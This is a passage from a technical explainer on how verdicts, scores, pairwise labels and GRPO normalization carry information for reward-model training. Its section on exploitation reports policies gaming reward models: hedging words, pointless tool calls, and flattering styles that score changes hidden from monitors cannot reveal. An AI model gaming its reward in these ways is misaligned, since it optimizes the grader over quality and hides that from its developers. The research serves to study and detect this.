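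Other judges use even short scales unevenly. Twelve of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* (2026) used only four points of a five-point scale for coherence. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions across a scale from 1 to 10, while the larger of two Qwen3 models put most of its scores close to 10. A judge that gives nearly every solution the same score transmits little information, even if its scale has many points.

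A judge can also rate the same answer differently from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer from the same judge, sampling its tokens with some randomness. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. Most ratings fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so even small fluctuations could change which answer scored higher.

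A judge's token probabilities can contain finer distinctions than its output shows. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 4 with probability 0.6, but puts the remaining 0.4 on a 5 for the first and on a 3 for the second. The most likely rating is 4 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the probability-weighted average instead, which is 4.4 for the first and 3.6 for the second. A language model's accept-or-reject verdict is often a thresholded score, and Gondara and colleagues note that the same calculation would turn such a judge into a nearly continuous one.

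### Errors that repeat

A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeated readings add no information to the first. Its errors are a fixed function of the text, like the judge's bonus for courtesy in the running example. If the errors were purely random, a developer could reduce them by averaging. Fifteen independent readings of the same answer would then raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 15 and the information from half a bit to two bits.

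When a continuous score has almost no randomness, any of its entropy that isn't information about quality reflects the grader's own rule. If the score has 3 bits of entropy and carries half a bit about quality, the other 2.5 bits reflect that rule.

Measurements by Gondara and colleagues allow a rough estimate for a real judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It always output its most likely rating, so chance had little effect on its ratings. Its accept-or-reject verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.64 with GPT-4's ratings, which served as the reference, and its scores from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of 0.72. If the underlying judgements were normally distributed, the verdicts would carry about 0.35 bits of information about GPT-4's ratings and the scores about 0.57.

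| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Entropy in bits | Estimated bits about the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 100 | 3.18 | 0.57 |
| Difference | 2.18 | 0.22 |

Only about a tenth of the entropy that the continuous score adds to the verdict is information about GPT-4's ratings, the reference. The rest reflects differences between DeepSeek's scoring and GPT-4's. Some of these differences may be improvements, since GPT-4's ratings can also be wrong, but the score gives no way to tell which.

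Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Several answers are equally correct because the tournament had singles and doubles champions. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who did not win, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

They then tested four reward models on prompts with several acceptable answers. The models scored acceptable answers above unacceptable ones in 93% to 99% of pairs. But they gave two equally good (or equally bad) answers similar scores in only 35% to 45% of pairs, even when "similar" allowed a gap of up to 10% of the range of scores for that prompt. Standard tests of reward models mostly measure whether a model can separate good answers from bad ones, so a model can do very well on them while most of the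 fine variation in its scores is unrelated to quality.

The choice of scale can introduce a consistent error. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored identical answers on thirteen numerical scales, and the average scores differed even after conversion to a common range. A shift that is the same for every answer doesn't affect training, because subtracting the baseline removes it, but if the grader scores some answers higher than equally good ones, the difference remains in the advantages.

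### Training with verdicts, scores or both

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared a binary checker with a continuous reward model as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, scores the whole solution, while the checker tests only the final answer.

Before training, they measured both graders on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The checker never accepted a wrong solution but rejected 32% of the correct ones. Accepting every solution that the reward model scored at 3 or higher missed 16% of the correct ones and let through 34% of the wrong ones. From these rates one can calculate the information about correctness:

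| Signal | Bits about correctness |
|---|---|
| Checker's verdict | 0.47 |
| Reward model, best single threshold tested | 0.20 |
| Reward model, four thresholds (five grades) | 0.24 |

Five grades carry slightly more information than one threshold, as expected, and the full score may carry a little more. But the checker's single bit carried about twice as much, even though the problems were chosen because they are difficult for checkers.

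Tao and colleagues trained on either 2,000 problems whose answers a program can easily check or 2,000 whose answers are hard for a program to check. They also tested a combined reward called HERO, which groups rollouts by the checker's verdict and then uses the reward model to score them within each group. With a range of 0.05, failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05, so every pass scores higher than every failure. The table shows average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and two with answers that are hard to check.

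| Reward | Easy to check in training: easy tests | Easy to check in training: hard tests | Hard to check in training: easy tests | Hard to check in training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Continuous score | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary verdict | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Combined | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

With a reliable checker, verdicts beat scores by two to three points, although the scores had many more possible values. When the checker often failed to recognize correct answers, scores beat verdicts by almost eight points on the easy tests, but not on the hard ones. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, the two rewards differed by at most about three points.

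The combined reward came first in all four columns. Part of its lead comes from giving more weight to problems on which the scores vary widely. Without this weighting, accuracy on the easy tests was 60.8%, still above the 58.3% for verdicts alone. Grading failures helped most. Doing so while leaving passes ungraded raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the others. One likely reason is that, without these grades, a group in which every rollout fails produces no update. The combined reward also adds a second grader, so its gain can't be attributed to the finer scale alone.

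Gondara and colleagues also kept the same grader and changed only the score format, but in a different kind of training. They used DeepSeek's scores to select the best answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them. Verdicts left answers tied for first place in about 78% of prompts, compared with 45% for scores from 0 to 100, so most selections based on verdicts were random. Yet no format clearly produced a better model. Models trained on answers selected by verdict did slightly worse than those trained on answers selected by 0–100 scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small for the experiment to confirm. Choosing randomly among accepted answers may do little harm if most of them are good enough.

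### Why the spread of scores matters

How fast a policy learns depends on more than the information in the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the policy's own answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

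(reward variance)^(−1/3)

when other factors stay the same. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The reason is that the gradient shrinks as the scores of likely answers move closer together, whether or not their order is correct. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so Razin and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally.

The experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for people's true preferences and trained five new reward models on its judgements. A sixth reward used ArmoRM's own scores, compressed to lie closer together in the same order. All six rewards were put on a common scale, and each was used to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

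| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.31–0.63 | 59–66% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

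Compression that preserves the order of ArmoRM's scores is reversible, so the compressed reward contains exactly as much information as the original scores. But the policy-gradient update multiplies each gradient by the compressed reward without reversing the compression, so a bit count alone doesn't capture how compression changes the update.

Thresholding can have the opposite effect. In the running example, the eight continuous scores have a variance of 0.067, while the verdicts that pass the top three answers have a variance of 0.234. The threshold discards about 2 of the 3 bits and more than triples the variance. This advantage disappears when passes are rare, because the variance of a verdict is p(1 − p), or only 0.0099 at a pass rate of 1%. (GRPO also divides by the spread within each group, which changes the effect of variance and which a later section covers.)

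High reward variance does not guarantee a good policy. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the fastest growth in its own reward, but its low accuracy kept the true reward from growing as much. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the effect of variance depends on its source. It helps the policy when it separates good answers from bad ones, but score differences between equally good answers teach the policy to pursue something other than answer quality.

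### Exploiting the decimals

A policy can learn a reward model's errors because they repeat. Viswanathan and colleagues showed this by training a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the comparisons, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse, while it hedged more and more throughout. After 32 steps, it answered a riddle by saying the solution was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it was putting "possibly" in almost every sentence.

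Their remedy makes the reward coarser without using a fixed threshold:

1. The reward model scores each answer four more times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. The spread of these scores gives an estimate of its uncertainty.
2. An algorithm groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen margin.
3. All answers in a group get the same whole number as their reward, with higher numbers for better groups.

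With this reward, the policy hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions. The placement of the score boundaries matters as much as their number. On the test with several acceptable answers, a threshold at the median score separated good answers from bad ones in about two thirds of pairs, while the grouped scores did so in 83% to 97%.

The method also worked with the four existing reward models. The 24 comparisons of raw and grouped scores covered three tests and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Grouping improved accuracy by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons and made no clear difference in the others. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per condition. Some of the benefit came from preventing losses in accuracy rather than adding new ability. With one reward model, training with raw scores lowered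 accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training with grouped scores lowered it to 45.9%.

Two other projects report similar results. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) rounded its reward model's scores into a few intervals. Using the raw scores instead lowered the average result from 34.5 to 32.3, about as much as removing the reward model. The paper attributes this drop to exploitation late in training. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, discrete rewards derived from a reward model gave better results than its continuous output, and the policy began to exploit the reward model later.

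A continuous reward can be exploited even when no neural network computes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent whose reward measured how many words its answer shared with the correct one. Partial credit usefully separated rollouts that a verdict would all have failed. But the agent started to make pointless tool calls, and training collapsed, because the reward did not depend on how much the agent searched or whether evidence supported its answer. The collection recommends continuous rewards when they measure the goal itself, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true region of an image.

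Coarse rewards also create a safety problem, because they hide changes from the developers who monitor training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, considers a judge that scores an answer on several criteria and reports only pass or fail for each. A policy could push its scores further from the threshold, or closer to it, without changing any verdict. If the scores follow bell curves, adding a third grade such as "partially met" makes any uniform stretching of this kind detectable. In simulations based on a real judge with seven criteria, a statistical test using three grades on 1,024 answers detected a stretch by a factor of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time, though the stretch left no trace in the pass/fail verdicts.

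Some kinds of exploitation can't be detected from grades, however many are collected. If a flattering style raises the scores on all criteria in the same proportions as real improvement would, the two look identical even on a continuous scale. Cole constructed two policies whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, although the judge's grades for them had exactly the same distribution. Searches among the answers of policies trained in the ordinary way found no exact case of this kind, but ruling one out would require evidence from outside the grader, such as stored correct answers or a second, independent judge.

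## What pairwise labels and rankings keep of a score

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. A pairwise label records only that preference, and reward models usually learn continuous scores from many such labels. How much information a label keeps about a score depends on how consistently the grader compares answers.

### From score gaps to preferences

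The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as ln(P/(1 − P)), so if independent labels favour one answer 88% of the time, its reward is about 2 higher.

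The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the predictions. Labels therefore determine the rewards only up to an additive constant.

### A random label can be informative or empty

A pairwise label has its highest entropy, one bit, when the two answers are equally good. But the grader chooses almost at random between close answers, so most of that entropy is noise, and high entropy doesn't make close pairs the most informative.

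The running example shows how both can be true. Suppose a score difference of 0.10 corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The table compares four pairs, assuming we know the size of each gap but not which answer is better.

| Pair | Score gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.05 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.235 |
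| A and B | 0.10 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.197 |
| C and D | 0.20 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| A and H | 0.75 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

The fourth column is one bit minus the entropy of the grader's noise. The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a label's probability responds to a small change in the gap. It equals the squared slope of that probability divided by the label's variance. For the logistic function, the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so

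Fisher information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at ¼, when p is one half. With n independent labels, the best estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). A hundred labels on E and F would measure their gap to within about 0.02 on the score scale. A hundred labels on A and H would probably all favour A, which would establish the order but give little information about whether the gap is 0.75 or 0.95.

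A single label is therefore most likely to show which answer scores higher when the gap is wide, but the size of the gap is easiest to estimate from many labels when it is narrow. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses Fisher information to choose which pairs people should label. It gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is. In a reward model, the Fisher information also depends on how much the two answers differ in the features the model uses. Two nearly identical answers split the votes evenly and give the model almost no information. Picking pairs by entropy alone ignores this difference in features. In tests with three language models and two datasets, selection by Fisher information was among the best and most stable of eight methods.

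An even split between two answers can also mean that the grader missed the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor β, so the better answer wins with probability p = σ(β · gap). At β = 0 the label is a fair coin flip, which has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the answers. The label's Fisher information about the gap is β²p(1 − p), so for a close pair, halving β cuts that information to about a quarter.

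The number of labels needed to find the better answer grows accordingly. For E and F, a majority vote needs about 43 independent labels to be right 95% of the time. If the grader gave a tenth as much attention, it would need about 4,300. Xing proves that no other way of using the labels avoids this growth. A large gap that graders barely notice also produces the same votes as a small gap that they see clearly, so the labels can't be used to tell which case applies. A fluent answer with a well-hidden error could therefore look about as good as a correct one, however many people compare them.

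### Why 28 comparisons do not make 28 bits

One comparison has two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. A full ordering of the eight answers is one of 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits. Eight binary verdicts carry at most 8 bits, and eight scores in hundredths carry at most 53.3 bits.

The eight answers form 28 pairs, but a consistent grader that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so the third label adds no information. The 28 labels could form about 268 million patterns, of which only 40,320 correspond to an order. A good sorting procedure, which chooses each pair based on earlier labels, needs at most 16 comparisons.

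An inconsistent grader can also produce patterns that fit no ranking, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Its labels then have more entropy, but they still cannot carry more than 15.3 bits about the true order.

The most information a ranking can carry per answer rises with the size of the group, from 0.5 bits with two answers to 1.9 with eight and 3.7 with 32. When a group has only two answers, GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference because it divides by the standard deviation, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

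How developers build the pairs also affects how many bits a label can carry. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a biased judge's labels can pass on its favourite animal. The judge picks the best and the worst of five answers, which selects one of 20 ordered pairs and can carry up to 4.3 bits, although the paper describes the channel as one bit per sample.

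### What an ordering loses and gains

An ordering shows which responses scored higher, but not by how much. If a perfectly consistent grader compares every pair, each response wins one more comparison than the one ranked just below it, whether their scores are close or far apart.

Noise in the comparisons makes some of the distances recoverable. With the inconsistent grader from the table above, C wins 1.5 more comparisons than D on average, while E wins only 0.5 more than F. Fitting a model such as Bradley–Terry to many labels turns these win frequencies into distances. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) recommends this over counting wins. Win counts usually give the right order but not the size of the differences. The guide cites an experiment in which fitted values matched people's direct ratings more closely than win counts did.

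Comparing answers within a group can't show whether they are all bad. If all eight are wrong, training on verdicts produces no update, but training on an ordering still rewards the best wrong answer as if it were correct. Even in the running example, answer D fails its verdict but wins four of seven comparisons, slightly more than average, so training on wins makes the model more likely to produce it. Recovering the verdicts from the ordering also requires knowing where the pass mark falls. There are nine possible positions, from above A to below H, so specifying the right one takes up to 3.17 more bits.

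Pairwise labels and rankings don't require graders to share a scale. Suppose one grader would give answer A 0.90 and answer C 0.70, and a stricter grader scores everything 0.30 lower. If the strict grader scores A and the lenient one scores C, A receives 0.60 and C receives 0.70, so the better answer gets the lower score. Either grader would have ranked A higher if they had compared the two directly. The same problem arises when a single grader's standards drift over time.

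### When people compare better than they score

Two scores show which item is rated higher, so the data processing inequality seems to imply that comparisons can never be more informative than scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table gives the revised figures from a fuller version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

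| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
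| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

(The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often participants disagreed.)

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in all but the last, though several of the differences are small. The 2014 version reported 46% errors for scoring city distances, and the correction to 20% removes the most striking result. The remaining advantage does not violate the data processing inequality, which would apply if people compared items by scoring both and then subtracting, but they evidently do not.

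More accurate comparisons still carry only one bit each, so Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives better estimates from the same number of judgements. They model a score as the true quality plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_c². A comparison is the sign of the difference in quality after adding noise with variance σ_o². For a large number of judgements, they prove that

- comparisons give the smaller error if (5/κ²) · σ_o² < σ_c²
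- scores give the smaller error if 0.0008 · κ · σ_o² > σ_c²

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the largest quality an item can have, with average quality set to zero. The choice between the two formats depends only on the noise and the range of quality, because the number of items and the number of judgements affect both formats equally.

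Neither condition settles which format is better over a very wide range of noise levels. Since κ is at most ¼, the proof guarantees that comparisons are better only when their noise variance is less than one eightieth of the scores', and scores need an even larger margin. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both formats on a few items with known answers. When they combined the judgements of five participants, comparisons halved the squared error for city distances and reduced it somewhat for piano notes. The formats tied on spelling mistakes, where their noise had been similar. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks.

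### Language models as judges of pairs

Language-model judges show a similar pattern, partly because they use so few of the values on their scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two directly. Landesberg used stored quality ratings as the reference.

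| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

The last column shows the judge's improvement over random choice as a share of the improvement from always choosing the better answer. The tie and agreement rates imply that a direct comparison carried roughly 0.29 bits about which answer the reference preferred, while a pair of scores carried only about 0.08. Where the scores tied but the reference did not, the judge nearly always picked a winner when asked to compare and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. Its accuracy rose from 66% on small gaps to 94% on large ones, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

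The advantage did not carry over to choosing the best of four answers when Landesberg accounted strictly for the tokens each method used. Comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring the four answers, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of answers, so 32 rollouts need 32 scores but form 496 pairs. Landesberg tested only the selection of finished answers and did not train a policy on either format.

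Judges can also pick a winner when they have little reason to prefer either answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, and on one question 56% did. When the same models scored the answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 to 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. A majority vote needed 11 comparisons on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

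Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the answers differ little or not at all. Landesberg's results suggest that the scores may instead have missed real differences. Both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale, and on half of the questions at most about 5% of the verdicts differed from the majority. But a consistent preference may not reflect quality. One of the two judges favoured the first answer shown on 21 of 29 questions, and repeating the comparison in the same order would only reproduce such a bias.

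### Training on the labels directly

Developers can use pairwise labels in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it maximizes

log σ( log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. (A constant that sets the strength of the labels is left out.) This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a substitution. The reward of an answer is now the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the opposite label. Labels that the policy already predicts confidently have little effect.

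Each label contributes at most one bit about the people who gave it, so 50,000 labels contribute at most 50,000 bits. The answers in the pairs may contain far more information, but that information comes from those people only if they also chose or wrote the answers.

### Turning labels into a reusable score

The indirect route first fits a reward model r by maximizing the sum of log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over all labels. The reward model then gives each new rollout a continuous score during ordinary reinforcement learning.

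By the data processing inequality, a reward model's scores carry no more information about the labellers than the labels it learned from, however many rollouts it scores. Suppose it learned from 50,000 binary labels and then scores 5.3 million rollouts, the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run. At 3 bits of entropy per score, the scores total about 16 million bits, of which at most 50,000 are about the labellers. The rest come from what was already in the network before it was trained on the labels and from chance effects of that training. A policy trained on the scores can therefore learn far more bits about the reward model than the labels provided about people.

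Pooling the labels can also lose information, because a single score per answer cannot represent circular preferences. Xing looked for these in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. In about 15,000 votes on 32 models, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in preferences, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The loss was only about 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for chance. The circular patterns could have come from mixing different voters and questions, even if no individual voter was inconsistent.

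The pooled scores can reverse a majority preference. In an example based on Xing's, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards place B above A. For one set of rewards to fit all three results, A's lead over C would have to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. A's lead over C in the labels is much smaller than that, so the rewards can only approximate the results, and B's clear win over C raises its reward above A's. This pattern can arise if C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. DPO uses the same formula, so it has the same weakness.

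The indirect route often produces better policies despite these losses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two routes lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. It then compares them on summarization with Pythia models, using the same labels, starting model and optimizer for both. In the indirect version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Training on these pairs gave better summaries than training directly on the human labels, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained on those labels, without new human feedback.

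The extra training pairs contain no new human preferences, so the paper looks for an explanation in how hard each function is to learn. A learner can recognize a good route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn in every cell. If recognizing a good summary is also simpler than writing one, a reward model can learn the rule for recognizing one from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that do well under that rule, which are far fewer than all possible policies.

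Several results fit this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out labels better than policies trained on the same data, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at selecting summaries as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the indirect route barely helped, which counts against the idea that more generated pairs were enough. The experiments mainly cover one kind of task, and the paper presents its explanation as the one that survived the most tests, not as proven.

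## What group-relative normalization keeps and discards

Whichever format the grader uses, GRPO rescales the rewards before they affect the weights. In a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

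### The eight answers after normalization

The table applies the formula to the running example for three reward formats, ignoring δ.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from score | Advantage from verdict | Advantage from comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.55 | +1.29 | +1.53 |
| B | 0.80 | +1.16 | +1.29 | +1.09 |
| C | 0.70 | +0.77 | +1.29 | +0.65 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | −0.77 | +0.22 |
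| E | 0.40 | −0.39 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| F | 0.35 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.65 |
| G | 0.20 | −1.16 | −0.77 | −1.09 |
| H | 0.15 | −1.35 | −0.77 | −1.53 |

The scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.259, so A's advantage is 0.40/0.259 ≈ 1.55. If another grader scores the same answers from 0.504 down to 0.4965, with every gap a hundredth as large, the standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of 100 and the advantages stay the same. (With δ = 0.0001, they would be about 4% smaller.) Adding 0.05 to every score doesn't change the advantages either. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this as invariance to shifts and changes of scale.

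GRPO therefore discards each group's level, meaning how good the answers are on average, and its spread, meaning how much they differ. This loss is modest in bits, but it removes the information needed to tell whether any answer was good and whether the differences between answers were large enough to matter. Eight scores in hundredths carry at most 53.3 bits. Someone who saw only the advantages could work out the scores except for the lowest one and a common multiplier for the gaps. These two unknowns leave at most 5,050 possibilities, or 12.3 bits, so at least 41 of the 53.3 bits remain.

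Normalization discards no information when the reward is the number of comparisons an answer won. In a full ranking of eight answers, the mean is always 3.5 wins and the standard deviation always 2.29, so the win counts contain no information about the group's level or spread for normalization to remove.

### With two rollouts, only the sign survives

In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the rewards. Each reward is half the gap away from it, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1. Answers A and H, which are 0.75 apart, get the same advantages as E and F, which are 0.05 apart. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation. The advantages are then ±0.71, still regardless of the gap.)

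Two scores in hundredths carry up to 13.3 bits. Normalizing the pair leaves only three possible outcomes, counting a tie, so at most 1.58 bits remain. A developer who trains on pairs with a continuous reward model is in effect using pairwise labels. Vojnovic and Yun show that, apart from constants, the training objective becomes the probability that an answer from the new policy beats one from the old policy. Random noise in the scores would restore some information about how far apart the two answers are, as it does for ordinary pairwise labels, but a trained reward model's scores contain almost no noise.

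Group-relative normalization discards the absolute size of the gaps between rewards, however large the group, though larger groups do preserve the gaps' relative sizes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one scores Δ higher than the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β eventually multiplies the better answer's starting odds by exp(Δ/β), so a larger gap produces a stronger preference. Under GRPO with very large groups, the expected gain and the standard deviation are both proportional to Δ, so Δ cancels and the final policy depends only on the penalty and the starting odds.

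### Verdicts keep their pattern but change their weight

Normalized verdicts still show which rollouts passed, except when all of them pass or all fail. Eight verdicts can form 256 patterns, and normalization merges only those two, because both become eight zeros. Normalization has a much larger effect on how strongly each question influences the policy.

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive this weight. If a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying each advantage by the share of rollouts that receive it gives √(p(1 − p)) for the passes and the same amount with a minus sign for the failures. The average update from the group is therefore

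√(p(1 − p)) · (average gradient of passes − average gradient of failures)

If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing, the factor would be p(1 − p).

| Pass rate p | Weight without division | Weight with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, a question with a pass rate of 0.1 has 36% of the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. The division raises this to 60%.

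The bracket in the formula is larger for hard questions, so these figures don't mean that GRPO neglects them. In expectation, the bracket equals the gradient of the pass rate divided by p(1 − p). Subtracting the mean alone therefore gives the same weight to a given rise in the pass rate on every question. GRPO multiplies that weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 3.3 at 0.1.

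Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare training methods on this second scale in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They note that GRPO's weight grows roughly as 1/√p for hard questions, but also rises again as p approaches 1. GRPO thus favours questions the policy almost always solves as much as those it almost never solves.

According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with binary rewards and large groups in effect maximizes (2/π) · arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Raising the pass rate from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds 0.205 to this objective, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.064.

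Single rollouts can also get very large advantages. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, tracked advantages while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. As accuracy rose, the advantages of correct rollouts shrank towards zero, while the increasingly rare failures got large negative ones. If 31 of 32 rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.18 and the single failure has −5.57. Checker errors on easy questions are therefore harmful, because a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects can get the advantage with the largest magnitude in the batch.

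### Groups in which every verdict agrees

All G verdicts in a group are the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Such a group has zero variance, so it produces no update, even though it takes as much computation as any other.

| Pass rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
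| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

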